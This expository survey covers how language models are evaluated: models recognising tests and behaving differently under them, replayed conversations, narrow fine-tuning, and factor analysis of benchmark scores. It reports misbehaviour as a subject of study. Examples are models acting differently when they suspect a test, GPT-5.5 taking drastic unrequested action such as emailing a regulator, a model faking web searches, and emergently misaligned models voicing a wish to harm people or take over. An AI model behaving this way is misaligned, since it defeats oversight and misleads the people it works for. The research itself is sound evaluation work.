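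Needham and colleagues used transcript classification in their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated this part of the study with 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). They report that people scored 0.819 on the original study's chat transcripts. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Within a family of models, training to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, whereas a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

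Some of these models were recognising only the format of a prompt. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts whose format and purpose varied independently, so a real user's question might be laid out like an exam question. On these prompts, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It correctly classified more than 90% of the exam-style prompts that came from tests, but almost none of those that came from ordinary use.

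A model can often recognise a test from its format alone, though, because most tests look different from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

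GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested much less often when nobody asked. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), its reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They consider prompted classification closer to an upper bound, since a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise.

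Manek compared probes with the models' own classifications. He built the probes from 203 pairs of prompts, one of each pair from a test and the other from ordinary use, and applied them to 400 further prompts. He then asked the models to classify the same 400 prompts in words. Here are five of the 11 models:

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Model's accuracy when asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
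| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |

The small Gemma model did well on both measures and the large one did badly on both, so evaluation awareness does not always grow with size. For Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt even though the models' answers were no better than guessing. A tester with only black-box access would have missed this separation.

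The two columns are not directly comparable. A model that always answered "deployment" would have an accuracy of 50%, but its AUROC would be 1 if it gave every test a slightly higher probability of being a test than it gave any real prompt. Part of the gap may therefore come from a bias towards one answer. Manek also chose each probe's best layer using the same prompts on which he reports its results, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

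*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. The probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but a judge model found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. But shifting a model's activations in the test-like direction made its responses mention being tested more often, so the direction evidently can influence what a model writes.

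### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Researchers can't tell whether recognition changes behaviour just by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the prompts that lead it to mention one may also be more extreme. A better experiment keeps the task the same and varies how much the situation seems like a test.

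Nayan and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests. Across 35 models, average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both additions reduced compliance, so the drop under grading is not good evidence that models behave better because they are being watched.

A 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, introduced tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Williams and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-5.2 and used the paper's method of checking the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised it was being tested. They report that this recognition seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated ordinary use. This finding depends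 on the written reasoning accurately explaining why the model acted, which it does not always do.

Developers can intervene more directly by weakening a model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and follow harmful instructions from whoever had deployed it, but most other results changed little.

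Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Or it may identify misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use and the test results would be accurate. Weakening the representation during real attempts at misuse could help decide between them. If that also made the model more cooperative, the second explanation would be more likely.

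Such interventions can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways. In Gemma 2 27B, Armstrong removed the direction that carried the influence of earlier answers, and the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text. This stopped when he left the first token of each text unchanged. Researchers can check for general damage by also removing a random direction.

Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

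The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. A model that suspects its input contains a planted instruction has a reason to ignore a warning. But the researchers only roughly matched the tests to the real cases, and the runs with wrong guesses may have differed in other ways.

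Some suspicion doesn't distort a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. An agent that finds a colleague's password in a file might suspect a trap in a real office too. If such tasks are as common in the test as in real use, this suspicion affects both equally. But a badly simulated office arouses suspicion only in the test, which can distort the result.

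System cards (developers' reports on the testing of new models) from 2026 suggest that evaluation awareness is increasing. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for examining a model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 for evaluation awareness means that the internal evidence connects recognition to a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of transcripts with such scores:

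| Model | Transcripts scoring at least 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card says little about how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A tester needs both to correct the results.

Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, remarks about testing became more frequent in that model, while a separate automated audit suggested the opposite trend.

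### Stronger tests are often easier to recognise

Raising the intensity of a test can make it less like ordinary use. Suppose a coding agent can save time by skipping a required safety check, and a tester varies how much time it would save. If the agent recognises the test, it skips the check in 2% of runs, however much time is at stake. If it doesn't recognise the test, it skips the check more often as the saving grows. But a larger saving also makes the scenario less plausible. With invented figures, the tester might see this:

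| Time saved | Runs in which the agent recognises the test | Skips the check if it does not recognise the test | Skips the check overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 20% | 14.6% |
| 1 day | 70% | 40% | 13.4% |
| 1 month | 95% | 60% | 4.9% |

For a saving of one day, the overall rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%, or 13.4%. The temptation grows stronger throughout, and the final drop comes from the agent recognising the test. The tester sees only the last column and might conclude instead that the agent becomes more careful when it has the most to gain.

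Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test would only partly solve the problem. If the agent mentions half of the tests it recognises, the tester who offers a saving of one day discards 35 of 100 runs. In 35 of the remaining 65, the agent recognised the test without mentioning it. The check is missing from 19.5% of the 65, which is still less than half of the true 40%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found a similar trade-off between intensity and realism in automated audits, in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while the model under test responds. In one set of audits, they gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 so that it could try several approaches. In another, they used roughly the same amount of computation to have the auditor draft each message several times, using criticism from a copy of the model under test to make it more realistic.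 The longer audits found more concerning behaviour, but the redrafted ones were more realistic.

The researchers measured realism by giving a copy of the tested model one audit and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. Audits would win half the time if they were indistinguishable from real transcripts. Redrafting raised the share of audits that won from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Copies of the same model guided the redrafting and judged the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

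The more realistic audits also brought out different behaviour. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but went along with harm that the realistic audits gradually built into routine work. A tester who compares only total scores would miss that the two kinds of audit measure different tendencies.

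### Replaying real conversations

A tester can reuse a real situation instead of inventing a realistic one. Williams and colleagues took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2's rates on three measures of evaluation awareness in these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

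The replays also predicted misbehaviour after release fairly well. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

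Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they worked with may have changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A model that tried to pick the real transcript from each pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI warned in the post that Infobae describes that inconsistent responses can reveal the simulation even when the conversation is real.

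Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Like any random sample, replays also seldom contain rare failures, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. And a tester who replays conversations unaltered can't gradually raise the stakes beyond what users have already tried.

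## Training a model a little to see what changes

Unlike the tests described so far, this one changes the model's weights. The tester trains the model briefly on one kind of example, then measures which of its other behaviours change. If training on task A also changes performance on task B, the model may use the same internal representation for both, such as a stored fact or a procedure.

Training a model takes more than black-box access, but the tester doesn't always need to see the weights. Some companies will train a copy of their model on a customer's examples and let the customer query the copy.

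Suppose a tester makes five copies of a language model, trains each on 50 examples of one kind, and tests every copy on four tasks. With invented figures, accuracy might change by these numbers of percentage points:

| Trained on | Base-9 addition | Base-9 subtraction | Spanish past tense | Spanish future tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base-9 addition | +30 | +18 | +4 | +3 |
| Base-9 subtraction | +17 | +28 | +3 | +4 |
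| Spanish past tense | +3 | +4 | +25 | +12 |
| Spanish future tense | +4 | +3 | +13 | +27 |
| Recipes | +3 | +4 | +3 | +4 |

Training on recipes, which are unrelated to the four tasks, still raised every score by three or four points, perhaps by teaching the model to keep to a format, so a rise of that size is not evidence that two tasks are linked. Training on either base-9 task raised the score on the other by 17 or 18 points, and training on either Spanish tense raised the score on the other by 12 or 13. Training on arithmetic helped with Spanish no more than training on recipes did.

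The table doesn't show what the tasks in a group have in common. The two arithmetic tasks might share a procedure for carrying, or the training might only have made the model better at reading base-9 numbers. To check, the tester could add a task that uses base-9 numbers but needs no carrying, such as picking the larger of two.

### Grouping sentence structures

In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) made early use of this method to map how language models group sentence structures. They took the idea from experiments on priming in people. Someone who has just read several sentences like "The girl gave the book to the teacher" expects "The man sold the car to his neighbour" more than "The man sold his neighbour the car".

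The researchers used 75 LSTMs, an older kind of language model. They trained each one further on 20 sentences with the same structure, then tested it on seven structures, with 50 sentences for each. Five of the structures contained a relative clause, as in "The letter that the lawyer wrote upset the judge" or "The letter written by the lawyer upset the judge". The other two joined verbs with "and", as in "The lawyer wrote the letter and upset the judge". The training and test sentences shared almost no words apart from function words such as "that" and "by".

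The researchers measured the change in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and if training raises the probability to 1/4, the surprisal falls to 2 bits. A larger fall suggests that the model represents the two structures more similarly. Surprisal fell more after any training for sentences that were more surprising at the start, so they subtracted this effect.

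For all seven structures, training a model on one structure lowered surprisal more on sentences with that structure than on sentences with other structures. Models trained on one kind of relative clause also improved more on the other kinds than on sentences with "and". Among the relative clauses, passive ones grouped together, and so did those that left out words such as "that".

Some of these groups may reflect individual words rather than grammar. Prasad and her co-authors repeated the analysis on models trained only on the 20 sentences, and these models grouped the relative clauses together about as strongly as the fully trained models did. The researchers suggest this was because only the other sentences contained "and". The narrower groups were stronger in the fully trained models, so shared function words alone can't explain them.

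Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed that a model can pass much of this test without grammar. Models that only count sequences of up to four words favoured the structure they had been trained on in six of the seven cases. LSTMs trained on the 20 sentences with their words in random order also did so in six cases. Both effects were smaller than the original one. Grammar might explain the difference, but Kodner and Gupta suspect that a combination of word order and related vocabulary does.

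A tester can also put the priming text in the prompt instead of training on it. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment that did this with single words. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) reports a priming experiment that controlled for shared words and similar meanings. Most of the models still showed some priming for most structures, which is better evidence that they represent some grammar.

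### What a model learns from a few new examples

A few examples are always compatible with many rules. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 will probably continue with 8, although infinitely many formulas give another number. A learner's tendency to choose some rules over others is its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this bias to test for a world model by training a model on small new tasks and checking whether it extrapolates as if it used that world model.

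One of their examples is a walk along a row of five squares. A model first learns to continue sequences of legal moves (left, right or stay) that start on square 1. The tester then labels each square 0 or 1 at random, trains the model on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final square, and records the labels the model gives to new sequences. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end on square 3, so a model that represents its position should give them the same label, whichever label square 3 has.

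The tester repeats this with 100 random sets of labels and calculates two scores. One is high if sequences that end on the same square get the same label, and the other is high if sequences that end on different squares often get different labels. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that labels everything 0 gets a perfect first score but fails the second. This test measures what a trained model learns next, rather than which continuations it allows, as in the same-state test that the taxi models failed.

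A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored only 0.48 and 0.68 on the row of squares. An LSTM did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one trained on no games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The Othello scores appear to miss something the transformer learned from the games. When Vafa and colleagues trained both transformers to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on games reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. One possible reason is that the test gives every board its own random label. A model that represents a board square by square might well give similar boards the same label, which lowers its second score.

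The researchers propose that the models group boards by which next moves are legal. The transformer gave different boards the same label more often when they allowed the same moves. But such boards may also look more alike, so this result doesn't fully rule out that the transformer groups boards by appearance.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

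They then trained it to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies. Here *r* is the distance between the sun and the planet, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses:

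| Source | Force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five galaxies, so the search and the training examples were good enough to reveal it.

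The transformer had a harder task than the control because it couldn't infer a small planet's mass from its orbit, which that mass barely affects. The researchers partly compensated by including two force values from each test orbit in the training examples. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search returned *m*₁/e^*r*, which at least grows with mass and shrinks with distance but is not Newton's law. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, but the predictions were still poor.

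Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each galaxy. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because all five samples came from the predictions of one trained model. If those predictions follow no simple formula, the search may fit chance features of each sample. The evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law is stronger.

Three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly failed to extrapolate the forces from ten examples in a prompt. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. These models had been trained on a lot of physics text, so their failure shows only that they didn't apply Newton's law here.

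*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the original failure to how the transformer received positions. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Using white-box access, Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of the bins. A model needs accurate positions to calculate the distances it uses to calculate gravity.

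They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. When a model was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. A model can't fit an ellipse to two positions, so it has to compute how the path is bending, which depends on the force.

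The models given more positions also made more accurate predictions. A model can therefore have a coherent description of orbits and still fail a test for Newton's law. The inductive-bias test compares a model with one proposed world model, so a low score doesn't show that the model has no world model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training on one task could change a language model's behaviour well beyond that task. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Some versions expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

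According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. In the second control, the answers still contained flawed code and only the apparent reason for writing it changed, so learning to write flawed code is not enough to produce the effect.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison with four models. They trained the two GPT models through OpenAI's programming interface. GPT-4o then scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better alignment:

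| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not damage the GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points. Training on insecure code lowered Qwen3's score by 32 points, so about a third of that drop may have come from the training process rather than the flaws in the code.

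*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports the effect after training on incorrect advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Subtly wrong answers produced a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Because training on so many subjects produces the effect, something specific to computer code is unlikely to explain it.

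Researchers have also looked for a shared cause inside the models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, and which became more active in the misaligned versions. Artificially strengthening the feature increased misaligned behaviour and weakening it reduced that behaviour, so it is probably part of the cause. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text, which suggests that the narrow training used a representation the model already had.

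Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations that correspond to "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both training and prompts could shift a model along these directions. But changing a behaviour through one direction doesn't show that the direction is its only cause.

### The persona selection model

To explain emergent misalignment and several similar results, Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic suggest that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

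Suppose three characters are possible, and each has some chance of writing insecure code when nobody has asked for it. With invented starting figures, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Character | At first | Chance of writing insecure code | After one insecure answer | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and well-meaning | 98% | 2% | 66% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 20% | 64% |
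| Careless | 1% | 40% | 14% | 29% |

A malicious character would also give harmful answers about other subjects. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters might be equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would stay the same. This fits the results with educational prompts and with inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers change the training prompt to request the bad behaviour explicitly and the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as this kind of updating, because later training also creates some new representations.

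The theory also explains results unrelated to malice. After training on archaic bird names, a model stated that the United States has 38 states, as a writer in the late nineteenth century might. Another model learned from statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

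Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a character but did it badly. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour counts as a failed simulation, few observations can count against it.

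The main open question is whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the underlying model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the underlying model is a neutral simulator, and only the characters have goals. On the "router" view, a simple mechanism switches between characters and may pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping the user talking.

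These views can predict the same outputs. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who answers honestly. A tester could try to distinguish these cases by asking about the Olympics and an unrelated event of 2023 in the same question, since only Alice could answer the part about 2023.

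An experiment with coin flips shows how hard it is to decide between the views. A user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a task it liked if the coin landed heads and one it disliked if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its assistant training, the model gave the two results roughly equal probability in such tests. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't the Assistant's own. The underlying model may have acquired those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes.

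Costa and Vicente propose that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to play characters in general. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. If training had changed only the Assistant, the other characters should have answered as before.

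None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, so a general loss of ability doesn't easily explain the change. But training on secure code produced much of the same change, so only part of it is specific to misalignment. Costa and Vicente also cite work by Li and colleagues that challenges the idea of a general switch to an evil character. In that work, a question's similarity to the training examples predicted harmful answers, and prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern.

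### Did the training create the link?

When training a model on one behaviour changes another, the training itself may have connected them. Suppose a model's tendency to answer a coding question rudely is *a* + *c*, its tendency to answer a health question rudely is *b* + *c*, and all three weights start at zero. Training the model to be rude about code raises *a* and *c* by 0.1 at each step, so it also becomes ruder about health, even though *c* had no effect on either answer before the training.

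In a second model, the health tendency is *b* + *c*², so *c* hardly affects it until *c* is large:

| Training steps | Coding, *a* + *c* | Health in the first model, *b* + *c* | Health in the second model, *b* + *c*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The two models look the same after ten steps, but after one step the health tendency is half the coding tendency in the first model and only a twentieth in the second. Testers can detect this difference by saving copies of the model at several stages of training (checkpoints) and testing each one. They also need a fine-grained measure of B, because all-or-nothing scoring can make a steady change look sudden.

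Transfer after a small amount of training shows that some weights can affect both behaviours, but the model may not have been using them for both before training. In the first model, even the smallest amount of training produces transfer, although the model never used *c* before. Transfer after less training is still better evidence of an earlier link, because less training is less likely to create a new one.

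The number of labelled examples can also change the result of the inductive-bias test. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for giving the same board the same label and 0.36 for telling different boards apart. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. Changing the number of training steps from 10 to 500 had much less effect. A tester who tried only one number of examples could therefore misjudge how the model groups boards.

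A tester can put the examples in a prompt instead of training on them, which rules out a link created by changes to the weights. Costa and Vicente cite a study in which narrow examples in a prompt were enough to produce emergent misalignment, so training isn't always necessary to connect the behaviours. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. This suggests that some of the pattern was present before the training, although the training may have strengthened it.

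Results also depend on which prompts the tester uses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) varied the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training examples, and the effect differed between test questions. Adding a code template to the prompt produced more misaligned answers than asking the questions alone. A tester who used only the plain questions would have underestimated how much the training had changed the model.

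## Finding common factors in many test results

Companies and researchers publish language models' scores on dozens of standard tests, or benchmarks. Anyone can arrange these scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and look for tests on which the same models do well. If models that are good at algebra are usually good at geometry too, but not especially good at history, algebra and geometry may both depend on an ability that history doesn't. This analysis requires only black-box access, and often no new testing.

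### From a table of scores to factors

Suppose eight models get these invented scores, in per cent, on four tests:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 76 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 76 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 66 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
| D | 60 | 66 | 76 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 54 | 44 | 50 |
| F | 54 | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| G | 50 | 44 | 60 | 54 |
| H | 44 | 50 | 54 | 60 |

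Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Every test here has an average score of 60. For algebra and geometry, we subtract 60 from each model's two scores, multiply the results, and average the products over the eight models, which gives 80. Dividing by the variance (the average squared distance from 60), which is 98 for both tests, gives a correlation of 0.82. History and geography also have a correlation of 0.82, but each mathematics test has a correlation of only 0.40 with history and with geography.

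Principal component analysis describes the same table using weighted sums of the scores. The first component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation between models, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Here the first component weights all four tests equally, so it amounts to a model's average score, and it accounts for 65% of the variation. The second is the difference between a model's mathematics scores and its other scores, and it accounts for 26%.

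Factor analysis starts from an assumption about how each score arises:

score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

A factor is an unobserved variable that has a different value for each model. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. A test's error term covers whatever affects only that test, such as an unusual answer format. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of a single test can end up in its components.

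Once we rescale the scores so that every test has a variance of 1, two factors fit the table. A mathematics factor has a loading of about 0.90 on algebra and geometry, and a knowledge factor has the same loading on history and geography. The correlation between the two factors is 0.49, so the correlation between algebra and history should be 0.90 × 0.49 × 0.90, or about 0.40, which matches the table.

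Another pair of factors fits equally well. One is a general factor with a loading of 0.78 on every test. The other is uncorrelated with it and has a loading of 0.46 on the mathematics tests and −0.46 on the others. The correlation is then 0.78² + 0.46² = 0.82 between algebra and geometry, and 0.78² − 0.46² = 0.40 between algebra and history. We can't tell from the scores whether the models have two related abilities or one general ability and a leaning towards one subject, just as we can't work out the coordinates of a language model's hidden vector from its logits.

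In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was responsible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, but psychologists still dispute its cause. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests. For example, if there are 100 independent processes and each test uses 60 at random, two tests will share about 36. Their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6, even without any general ability.

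### Three factors or one

In what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. They used scores on 27 tasks, whose average correlation was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation:

- comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage (33%)
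- language modelling, or predicting the next word of ordinary text (31%)
- reasoning, such as solving mathematics problems (17%)

Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling. This resembles a dissociation, although these models also differed in other ways.

The factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. A second statistical method did produce similar groups. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related models, which account for almost four-fifths of its variance. These two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT-davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Many tasks may therefore be in the reasoning group only because these two models did unusually well on them, for whatever reason.

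Most later studies found one dominant factor or component. Kearns describes two studies from 2024, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ruan and colleagues, then analyses a much larger collection of open models. Krakauer used a small set of well-known models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
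| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. For example, Kearns's figure is a share of the variation that the factors explain, whereas Krakauer's is a share of all the variation.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a more varied collection of benchmarks. Its index combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that models' actual scores were close to the ones the index predicts, which is not guaranteed when scores are forced onto one scale. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component accounted for about half the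 variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark.

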